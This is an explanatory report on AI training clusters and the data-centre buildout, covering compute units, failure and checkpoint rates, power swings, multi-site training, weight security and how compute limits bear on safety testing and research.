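# AI training infrastructure and the data-centre buildout: how they limit safety research and safe release

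## What frontier models need from data centres, and why safety work needs it too

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train and run them in data centres, groups of buildings that hold very large numbers of specialised chips and the equipment to power and cool them. The largest known site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, belongs to Amazon and serves the AI company Anthropic. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the site's computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

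People in the field call computing capacity "compute", whether they measure it in operations, chips or electrical power. Developers need compute to build models and sell access to them. They also need it to find out whether a model is dangerous and to make it less dangerous, so a shortage of chips or data centres could matter for safety.

### From pre-training to public release

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, the developer has the model predict very large amounts of data and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Each chip handles a share of the job and exchanges results with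 the others at every step, so pre-training needs fast links between chips as well as fast arithmetic. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which the run can restart after a fault. Testers can start work on a checkpoint before the run ends.

Before the final training run that produces a named model, developers use a great deal of compute to try out ideas at small scale, generate training data with older models, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs accounted for roughly 10 to 23 per cent of research and development compute spending at the three companies they examined.

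Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. Generating attempts depends mainly on how fast a chip can read its memory, while updating the weights depends on how fast it can calculate, as Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*. Developers can therefore use separate pools of chips for generating attempts and updating weights, and the first pool can mix old and new hardware from several sites. The cheapest chip in the paper cost about a ninth as much per hour as the Nvidia H800 and was still useful for short attempts.

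Post-training has its own bottlenecks. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because post-training gave better returns and the company could not quickly scale it up to GPT-4.5's level. If OpenAI had tried to scale up post-training on a model with as much pre-training as GPT-4.5, it would have run short of time and of compute for experiments.

Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, used to judge its risk. It consists mostly of inference, which means running a trained model. A serious evaluation also needs elicitation, in which testers give the model tools, better prompts, repeated tries and long running times to draw out its full ability. Every extra try uses more compute. Companies differ in how firmly they commit to a timetable for evaluations. *Evaluating AI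 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to "typically repeat evaluations as a frontier AI nears or completes training", and gives that developer zero for evaluation frequency because the promise doesn't specify an interval in time or compute.

The results inform the decision to release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted release among the options. Before any release, a company normally deploys the model internally, where its own staff and systems use it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) puts the length of this period at weeks or months. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have gone through it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists AI research,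 generating training data, evaluations, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure among the internal uses. A model can therefore affect its successors and their tests before any customer sees it.

After public release, millions of people may send requests, and the developer needs enough inference capacity to answer them at once. It also needs capacity to run safeguards alongside the model, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers for misuse.

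### Chips, megawatts and FLOP

Most of the chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, a market Nvidia dominates, though Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Beside the processor sits high-bandwidth memory, a small stack of very fast memory that has to hold the model's weights and working data. For each word or part of a word a model writes, it often has to read a lot of data and do comparatively little computation, so the speed of this memory limits how fast it can write, as SemiAnalysis' *High-bandwidth memory* explains. Only three companies make such memory at a globally competitive scale, in a handful of East Asian plants, according to Freed, Pilz and colleagues (2026), in *High Bandwidth Memory*. A developer can therefore run short of chips even with plenty of land and electricity.

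Servers combine AI chips with ordinary processors, storage and network links, and sit in cabinets called racks. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot remove that much heat efficiently, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to large coolers outdoors. Switches and cables connect the racks into a cluster.

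Discussions of these sites often use three units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and developers measure a training run by its total FLOP. H100-equivalents express a mixed stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), for example, counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. IT power is the electricity the computing equipment alone draws. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add roughly 20 to 40 per cent at peak.

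The calculation below uses OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to show how the units connect. The site has an estimated 824 megawatts of IT power, and the calculation assumes that Nvidia's GB200 systems fill all of it.

1. *From power to chips.* Each GPU draws up to about 1.2 kilowatts. The rest of the server multiplies that by 1.53, and switches and other shared equipment by a further 1.14, in the ratios that Epoch AI derives from Nvidia's designs. That makes about 2.09 kilowatts per GPU, so 824 megawatts can run about 394,000 of them.
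2. *From chips to speed.* Each GPU can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 8-bit precision common in frontier training, which gives the site about 2 × 10²¹. An H100 manages 1.979 × 10¹⁵ on the measure in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so the site holds just under a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's own estimate is 1,019,000.
3. *From speed to training FLOP.* Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. Real runs reach only part of peak speed, and Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training. At those rates a 90-day run on the entire site would total between 2.3 and 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or roughly five to eleven times the training compute of xAI's Grok 4.

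The last step is the weakest. Denain and Wu chose their range for an older chip at a different precision, and a company seldom uses a whole site for one training run. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu assume much lower rates, 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, so a megawatt yields fewer training FLOP there. Computing capacity per megawatt also depends on the type of chip. New Carlisle has more IT power than xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis (1,037 megawatts against 946) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,112,000). The power figures are also estimates, which Epoch AI expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80 per cent of the time.

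### Three uses for the same chips

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides a company's use of its chips into three broad categories. Capability research trains stronger models and looks for better methods, safety research makes models less likely to cause harm, and inference serves customers. In a worked example, Gan assumes that these take 50, 5 and 45 per cent of the chips respectively, but measured shares are much harder to find.

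Chips may not move freely between the three. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity, but it also warns that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. That worry has some basis in the hardware, since a chip that works well for serving customers may be a poor choice for pre-training. Safety work is less exposed to this problem because much of it is inference or small-scale training, which a wide range of chips can do.

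Alignment researchers, who try to give models the goals and behaviour their developers intend, retrain models in different ways and compare the results. Interpretability researchers run a model, record its internal activity and often train further networks to decode it. Evaluators may run the same task hundreds of times to catch a rare failure. All three groups need models close in ability to the ones they worry about, and those are the most expensive to run.

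Safeguards need more compute as models are used more. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers increasingly layer protections across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. A classifier that reads every request uses compute each time, and a system that monitors AI agents inside the company needs compute too. An accountant could reasonably record either under customers or operations, so a company's "safety share" is hard to determine. Research is also hard to categorise, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product.

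### How infrastructure could limit safety

Limits on chips, power and data centres could make companies less able to study, test and safely release their models. There are at least four ways this could happen, and one way the same limits could help.

Infrastructure limits safety research most directly when too little compute is left after capability research and customer use. This is an infrastructure problem only if safety researchers have useful work waiting for chips and a larger supply would reach them. In Gan's scenario, a company's stock of compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 per cent share for safety doubles too. If safety teams are still short after several such doublings, the cause is more likely to be the company's priorities than its supply of chips.

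Testing may also have to fit around construction and delivery dates. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model to estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States loses about $550 million in lifetime value for each year of delay. An owner facing such losses wants the chips in use from the day they arrive. If the next training run has a fixed start date, a team still testing the previous model may lose compute, staff or time. This pressure is limited, though, because the chips can serve an older model during testing, so the company forgoes only the extra revenue from the new one.

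Security can also limit a company that has plenty of compute, because it may lack a safe place to use it. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Large sites are hard to protect. About 3,000 people from many organisations worked at Abilene in July 2025, and the site's cooling equipment is visible from space. Anthropic and OpenAI also rent most of their compute from cloud companies, so their security depends partly on those companies' precautions. A cautious developer might therefore have to keep a dangerous model off some of its sites, or delay training it.

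Outsiders could have too little compute to check what companies claim. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, a thousand chips for 30 days cost between $1.1 million and $2.2 million, which a frontier developer can easily afford but which would be a large grant for a university. A researcher with the chips would still need a model to run on them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. They propose giving evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, which would largely let evaluators study the model where it already runs.

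The same chip shortage could also help safety. If it slows capability research, safety researchers have longer to prepare for each new level of ability. People who favour pacing want to slow capability progress deliberately, so that safety work can keep up. In Gan's analysis, slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also lengthens the period in which people use models at each risky level. A general shortage, unlike a deliberate shift of chips out of capability research, can also reduce the compute available for safety research. Whether safety gains on balance depends on how much of its progress needs compute and how much needs only people and time.

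### What different kinds of evidence can establish

No single source covers a whole route. Engineering reports from companies that train models describe how clusters fail and how much of their peak speed they deliver, but seldom who got the chips or why. Satellite images and permits are good evidence of dates and capacity, but much weaker evidence of use. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company occupies a site, let alone whether a given hall is training a model or testing one.

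Company accounts give more direct evidence of how companies allocate compute, but they rarely separate safety from other research. They also record spending, which is a poor guide to the number of operations performed when some workloads use chips far less efficiently than others. Experiments can show whether a safety method improves with more compute, but not whether any company is giving that method too little.

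The testing records that developers publish with new models sometimes state how many days and what access evaluators had. A test may be short because of a crowded cluster, a rival's launch or a manager's confidence, and the record usually doesn't show which. Surveys of outside researchers measure how often they feel short of compute, but we can only guess what they would have discovered with more. Cases in which a company held back a training run or a release come closest to direct evidence of cause, provided the stated reason is the real one, but there are few of them and companies choose which to describe. Formal models can show how a shortage might affect risk, including through any extra time it gives safety work. Their results depend on assumed numbers, and Gan presents the catastrophe probabilities in his model as risk judgments rather than estimates.

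## What engineering reports show about running a large training cluster

In 2024 Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a long account of how it trained Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The paper is old by the standards of the field, but few later reports give as much detail about a single run. Google, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Meta have since described parts of newer runs, some of them much larger.

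### How thousands of chips train one model

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, which grew to about 16 million tokens (words or parts of words) for Llama 3. The software then calculates the gradients, which show how to change each weight slightly to reduce the model's errors. A program called the optimiser uses the gradients to update the weights, and the next step starts from the new values. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a full batch. At the speed Meta recorded, 16,384 GPUs take about six seconds to process that batch.

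The model is also far too big for one GPU. At two bytes each, Llama 3's weights take up about 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The usual optimiser, Adam, needs about six times as much memory as the weights, as Wan, Liu and colleagues note in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Engineers therefore divide the work in several ways at once:

- *Data parallelism* gives each group of GPUs, called a replica, a copy of the model and its own share of the batch. At the end of the step the replicas add up their gradients so that all of them make the same update. The gradients contain one number for every weight, so this exchange is about as large as the model.
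- *Tensor parallelism* splits individual matrix multiplications between GPUs. The GPUs have to combine their partial results inside every layer of the model, many times per step, so engineers usually keep them within one server, where the links are fastest.
- *Pipeline parallelism* puts successive layers on successive GPUs, like stations on an assembly line. Each GPU passes its results only to the next, which needs less traffic, but the later GPUs wait for work at the start of a batch and the earlier ones wait at the end.
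- *Expert parallelism* suits mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The experts sit on different GPUs. In each such layer the network has to carry tokens to their experts and then bring the results back.

For most of its training, Llama 3 used groups of 8 GPUs for tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline positions and 128 data-parallel groups, for a total of 16,384 GPUs (8 × 16 × 128). For very long inputs, Meta also split each input between GPUs. The pipeline's idle time, as a fraction of its working time, is (*p* − 1)/(*v* × *m*), where *p* is the number of positions, *v* is the number of stages each position holds and *m* is the number of pieces the batch is cut into. In Meta's small example with four positions, two stages per position and ten pieces, this is 15 per cent.

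DeepSeek made different choices because its chips had slower links. It used the Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 that complies with export rules and whose links inside a server carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism for that reason, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with 16 pipeline positions and spread the experts over 64 GPUs at a time, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. For its next model, the company split the experts into waves, so that a GPU computes one wave while the data for the next is still travelling. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this completely hides the network delay for the larger V4 model if the links carry at least one gigabyte a second for every 6.1 trillion operations a second that the GPU performs. Links faster than that bring little benefit.

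Data parallelism works better over long distances than other forms of parallelism. In Meta's largest cluster, a message to a GPU in another building takes 30 times as long as one to a GPU in the same rack, so engineers keep each model replica in one building and send only the gradients between buildings.

Because of these exchanges, one failed chip can stop the whole job. A sum of gradients is incomplete until every replica has contributed, and a replica cannot contribute if one of its GPUs is missing. Standard communication software also fixes the list of participants when the job starts, so to replace one GPU, all the others have to stop, reconnect and reload the last checkpoint. A slow chip also delays the job, because thousands of others wait for it. *MCCL* (2026) describes these partial faults as harder to deal with than outright failures, since a degraded part can slow thousands of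 steps before anyone finds it.

Waiting is one reason a cluster never reaches its peak speed. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the number of operations per second that the model's own arithmetic requires, divided by the chips' peak rate. Llama 3's training reached an MFU of 43 per cent on 8,192 GPUs, 41 per cent on 16,384 and 38 per cent with very long inputs. These figures are for normal running and exclude time lost to failures.

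### How often large runs fail

Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of the Llama 3 training run. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the job. About 78 per cent of the 419 unexpected interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults, most often in the GPUs and their memory. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. The run still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training.

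Over the 54 days, an unexpected interruption came about every 3.1 hours. With 16,384 GPUs running, that is one interruption per roughly 50,700 GPU-hours, or nearly six years of operation for a single GPU. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 30 minutes. *MCCL* cites a similar result for network links alone, with the first failure in a 100,000-GPU cluster coming within half an hour if each link lasts five years on average.

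*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Meta's own 100,000-GPU cluster would have one failure every 18 minutes. The paper also reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that rate would mean one interruption every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. The two rates may differ because a new cluster fails more often than one from which engineers have already removed the weakest parts. Whatever the reason, predictions for larger clusters are uncertain by a factor of two or three.

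Restart time matters as much as the failure rate. At 98,000 GPUs, a full restart took Meta up to ten minutes, even after much optimisation. Re-establishing the network connections alone took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs. If a job is stopped for ten of every 18 minutes, it trains only 44 per cent of the time.

Meta's remedy is to restart only the replica that failed. Its engineers divided 98,000 GPUs in four buildings into 12 replicas of 8,192 and deliberately killed one. The other 11 continued training, and the twelfth later copied the current weights from a healthy replica and rejoined. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this approach raises effective training time from 44 to 80 per cent if each failure stalls the whole cluster for three minutes in total. In the test, the cluster stalled for about three minutes when the replica failed and another 100 seconds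 when it rejoined, which by the same method gives about 72 per cent. The engineers traced 90 seconds of the first stall to two fixable faults, but they had not yet repeated the test at full size.

Google uses a similar method. In the training run that *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes, hardware failures interrupted the job several times an hour. Each time, the system dropped the affected group of chips, lost tens of seconds, and continued at about 97 per cent of its normal speed. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) defines "goodput" as the share of time spent making effective progress, and reports 93 per cent for this run and 97 per cent for Gemini 1.0, which ran on a smaller scale. Debugging the model also meant that 4.5 per cent of the computed steps in the Gemini 2.5 run repeated or undid earlier ones.

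| Run | Chips | Interruptions | Useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 16,384 | One unexpected every 3.1 hours | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month job (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 | 28 separate runs in 10 days, on another job with 1,000 GPUs | Up to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 (*Gemini 2.5*) | Several groups of 8,960 | Several an hour | 93.4% |
| Meta, recurring job (Salpekar and colleagues) | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 95–97% |
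| Meta, full restarts (Salpekar and colleagues) | About 98,000 | One every 18 minutes (estimate) | 44% (calculated) |
| Meta, one replica at a time (Salpekar and colleagues) | About 98,000 | One every 18 minutes (estimate) | 80% (calculated) |

The companies define useful time in slightly different ways, so small differences between the rows mean little.

Some faults do not stop the job. A defective chip may produce a wrong number without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. The wrong number then enters the shared sum of gradients and reaches every copy of the model. Numerical faults caused 37 interruptions of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, and engineers traced them to seven machines in investigations that took hours to days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped to enormous values. Google now repeats any suspicious step immediately and compares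 the results chip by chip. It repeated about 0.25 per cent of Gemini 2.5's training steps, and 6 per cent of those repeats revealed corruption.

### How often to save

When a job restarts from a checkpoint, it loses all the work since that checkpoint. Frequent saving limits the loss, but saving also costs time if the GPUs have to wait. Suppose that each save stalls training for δ seconds, that saves come *T* seconds apart, and that failures come *M* seconds apart on average. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, so the share of time lost is roughly

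δ/*T* + *T*/(2*M*).

The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, at *T* = √(2δ*M*), an approximation that John Young published in 1974. The loss is then √(2δ/*M*).

If a save takes 30 seconds, a cluster with Llama 3's failure rate should save every 13.6 minutes and would lose about 7 per cent of its time. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with one failure every 30 minutes should save every 5.5 minutes and would lose about 18 per cent. These figures leave out restarts, which at ten minutes each would take another third of the larger cluster's time.

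The 30 seconds are an assumption, and good systems do far better. ByteDance's software saves after every step with less than 0.9 per cent overhead, because it keeps backups on other machines in the cluster rather than in remote storage. Meta's replica system writes to permanent storage every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour, since a failed replica can normally copy the latest weights from a healthy one. So failures don't put a hard limit on cluster size. Published runs on up to about 32,000 GPUs have kept losses from failures below 10 per cent. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta's evidence comes from one short test.

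### Power swings

When GPUs compute in step, their power draw rises and falls together. When an H100 pauses to communicate, its power draw falls by about 80 per cent within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026). If 50,000 GPUs drawing 700 watts each paused together, demand would fall by 28 megawatts and recover moments later. Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3.

An electricity grid has to keep supply and demand in constant balance. Slow, regular swings in demand are especially dangerous because they can match a frequency at which the grid's generators naturally oscillate, a problem analysed in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026). Faster swings stress transformers and power electronics. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) adds that large AI campuses concentrate hundreds of megawatts or more behind a single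 substation, with equipment designed for smoother industrial loads. *EasyRider* reports that some data-centre projects have already failed to win approval for this reason.

One remedy is to keep the chips busy. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs, where a small program on each GPU runs dummy calculations whenever training pauses and backs off when it resumes. The program removed the training-related power pulses and slowed training by less than 3 per cent, but it wastes electricity. *EasyRider* instead proposes a power supply in each rack that spreads a sudden drop in power draw over tens of seconds.

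Ardestani and colleagues report that electricity limits Meta's cluster more than the supply of chips does. They therefore planned to run each GPU at 960 watts instead of its maximum of 1,200. This made each GPU slower but let the available power supply more of them, which raised the cluster's total output by about 10 per cent.

### Training across several sites

If one site cannot get enough power, a developer can train a single model across several sites. Google trained the largest model in *Gemini* (2023) this way, and later Gemini 2.5. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as another model trained across several sites and xAI's Grok 3 as trained at one.

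Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States and connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each site would process its share of a batch in about five seconds and then exchange gradients with the others. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. With links of six petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, the exchange would take less than a quarter of a second, even for a model with 72 trillion weights. The run would take at most 5 per cent longer than on one site, and the network would cost about $410 million, under 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

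Engineers can also reduce the need for such links. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides a cluster into "learners", each of which trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. A central program collects one fragment of the model at a time, merges the versions from whichever learners are ready, and sends the result back. It merges each fragment once every 24 steps. The method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism, and a failure stops only one learner. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight learners kept 88 per cent of the cluster doing useful work, against 58 per cent for a conventional system that can drop failed chips and add them back later.

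The simulation exaggerates the method's advantage because it assumed that each chip fails once a year, three to six times as often as Meta's figures for its 16,384-GPU and 100,000-GPU clusters imply. The models the team trained scored about as well as conventionally trained ones, but they were small, with at most nine billion weights. It is not publicly known whether the method works equally well for a frontier model.

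Epoch AI expected companies to build single sites as large as they could and to spread training across several only when they had to, because more sites mean more permits, more complicated software and more links that can fail. Companies may now be reaching the point where they have to. Shilov reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (November 2026) that power and cooling limits were driving clusters beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to connect data centres across regions.

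Training across linked sites makes local power shortages less of a limit on capability research, so such shortages should give safety researchers less extra time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that distributed runs are also harder for outsiders to detect and shut down. However, linking sites also lets a developer use scattered capacity that would otherwise be too small for frontier training, which might ease competition for chips.

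### Protecting the weights

A training cluster holds many copies of the model weights that a thief would want. Meta's 98,000-GPU test kept 12 complete copies of the model in four buildings, in addition to the checkpoints in storage. Replicas that had failed fetched the weights from healthy ones over HTTP, the standard web protocol. These choices are sensible for reliability, but they also give an intruder inside the network more places to find the weights.

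*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, provides the usual standard for judging how well a developer protects model weights. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably keep out. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers who make a moderate effort. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 should stop those agencies' top-priority operations.

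Many of the measures for the middle levels restrict access by reducing the number of copies of the weights and the number of people who can reach them, and by tightening control over the software that uses them. Confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted outside a protected area while working on it, needs suitable hardware. For level 5, the RAND team also recommends completely isolated networks and physical limits on how much data can leave them.

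Limiting how fast data can leave a site gives a developer time to notice if someone is stealing model weights. Two trillion weights at one byte each take up two terabytes. A thief could copy them in under three minutes at 100 gigabits a second, but would need about six months at one megabit a second. Training makes such limits harder to apply because the cluster has to move a model's worth of data at every step. Developers can fairly easily limit the data leaving a whole site, but a multi-site run needs fast links between sites. Epoch AI's hypothetical network could carry an entire model between two cities in a fraction of a second. Developers would have to encrypt those links and protect both ends equally well.

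The engineering reports contain little about security, so the difficulty of adding it later has to be inferred from other changes they describe. Meta has to decide on the number of chips, the network and the cooling 6 to 12 months before a new chip becomes generally available. After installation, its engineers found that uneven rack placement left up to 10 per cent of the power unused, but they judged it impractical to move the GPU racks because that would have meant laying the fibre again and disrupting the cluster. Isolating a network or replacing chips that lack confidential computing would mean similar work on a site that is already earning money. Encryption, access rules and monitoring are easier to add. A developer that wants level 5 security for a future model therefore has to decide before construction, possibly before it knows whether the model will be dangerous enough to need it.

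### Testing, pausing and starting on time

A training run that saves every half hour produces more than a thousand checkpoints a month, and safety testers can load one onto other chips while training continues. They need to convert it first, because a checkpoint from thousands of training GPUs has the wrong layout for a small group of inference chips. Interpreting the results is harder, because the model has not finished pre-training or started post-training. Wan and colleagues describe late stages of pre-training that add skills such as reasoning and the use of long inputs. A worrying result is therefore informative immediately, but a weak result halfway through is poor evidence that the finished model will be safe.

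Pausing a run is technically routine. ByteDance's engineers restarted jobs 9,582 times in three months to change code or data, which was 17 per cent of all recorded incidents. The published breakdowns of interruptions at Meta and ByteDance have no category for safety evaluations. Testers may have done their work without stopping the runs, or nobody may have thought of stopping for a test.

Pausing a training run costs money because the chips sit idle. At the chip prices Denain and Wu assume, a ten-minute restart of 100,000 GPUs costs $25,000 to $50,000. A full day costs $3.6 million to $7.2 million, and 30 days cost $108 million to $216 million. These are upper estimates for a long pause, because the chips could be used for other work. Ardestani and colleagues note that Meta's cluster can run either training or inference. The engineering reports contain no figures for what a company loses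 when its new model is delayed.

A very large run also shouldn't stop abruptly. *EasyRider* points out that the sudden loss of a multi-gigawatt load can destabilise the grid. An operator can avoid this by reducing power gradually or keeping the chips busy for a while, but only if it has prepared to. Anyone who designs an emergency stop for training should include the electricity supplier in the plan.

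The reliability work also makes a compromise possible, although none of these reports proposes it. A system that can continue after losing one replica in twelve could lend that replica to testers. In Meta's cluster, they would get 8,192 GPUs and the run would slow by about a twelfth. In experiments on 256 GPUs, Meta found no lasting harm to a model when replicas left and rejoined. If that holds at full size, a company with such a cluster would have little technical reason to choose between proper testing and continued training.

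The start of a run is harder to move. The company has committed to chips and power many months earlier, and Ardestani and colleagues regard unused power as a larger loss than the electricity bill, because it means less computing capacity. Meta's engineers built a simulator on ordinary processors to find software faults before the GPUs arrived. The same team ran only one full-scale test of its new recovery system and had to wait for 100,000 GPUs to become free again before it could repeat the test. If engineers whose work directly speeds up training have to queue for the cluster, safety researchers who ask for a few weeks on it, or for a later start, probably have a harder case to make. The reports do not record any such request, and start dates can move, since Anthropic has delayed a pre-training run. But the company can calculate in advance what each day of delay will cost, while the benefit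 of another day of safety work is much harder to quantify.

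## What satellite images and permits show about the buildout

Developers rarely announce when a new data-centre building starts operating, so the best public record of construction comes from outside observers. Epoch AI uses satellite images, local permits and company statements to work out when each building starts operating. It also publishes its reasoning, so anyone can check its old forecasts against what companies later built.

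### How outsiders estimate a site's capacity

From above, a large AI data centre looks much like a warehouse, except for the cooling units, rows of backup generators and electricity substation. Epoch AI's researchers find most sites through news, company announcements and databases, and others while searching satellite images. They then look for permits. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application states how many there are and their size, and sometimes includes building plans.

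Almost all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, so the cooling equipment is a good clue to the power of the computers. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, the researchers worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. They then calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

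where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or 1.4 for most others, gives total facility power, the most that the whole site can draw. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The formula gives them a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

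If a company discloses how many chips it has, researchers can instead estimate a site's power by multiplying that number by the power each chip needs, which is more reliable. In September 2025, images of Colossus 2, the Memphis site of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment. SpaceX later stated in a share-offering document that the first cluster there had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets the 210 megawatts as power for the servers alone and adds 14 per cent for switches and other shared equipment, for a total of 239 megawatts. The estimate from the chillers was about 16 per cent lower.

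Errors can be much larger than that. A cooling unit may remove twice or half as much heat as the formula predicts, depending on how hard it runs. In practice the results have fallen between 77 and 118 per cent of other estimates, but the researchers had tuned the formula on some of the same cases, so this isn't an independent test. They also sometimes misread the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling, so for New Carlisle, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on roofs, generators, filings and an October 2025 remark by the head of Amazon Web Services that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana.

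A data centre's computing capacity is harder to estimate than its power because it depends on which chips are inside. Where the owner has disclosed nothing, Epoch AI assumes a mix based on what the owner had bought by the previous quarter. In November 2026 it changed the assumed mix for Huawei's Wuhu site in China. The site's estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its estimated power fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

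In November 2025 Epoch AI tracked 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the AI chips delivered worldwide. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the missing capacity is probably in smaller sites, sites that opened before 2024, and countries that publish few permits, so the data are much better on the largest sites than on the world total.

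### Growth and the largest sites

Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity has therefore grown about 3.3-fold a year and power about 2.3-fold, so each megawatt at the record sites supported roughly 40 per cent more computing capacity every year, presumably because their owners installed newer chips.

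A company's total stock of chips may grow more slowly than the largest site. But if it grows at anywhere near that rate, slow construction is unlikely to be the main reason safety teams remain short of chips.

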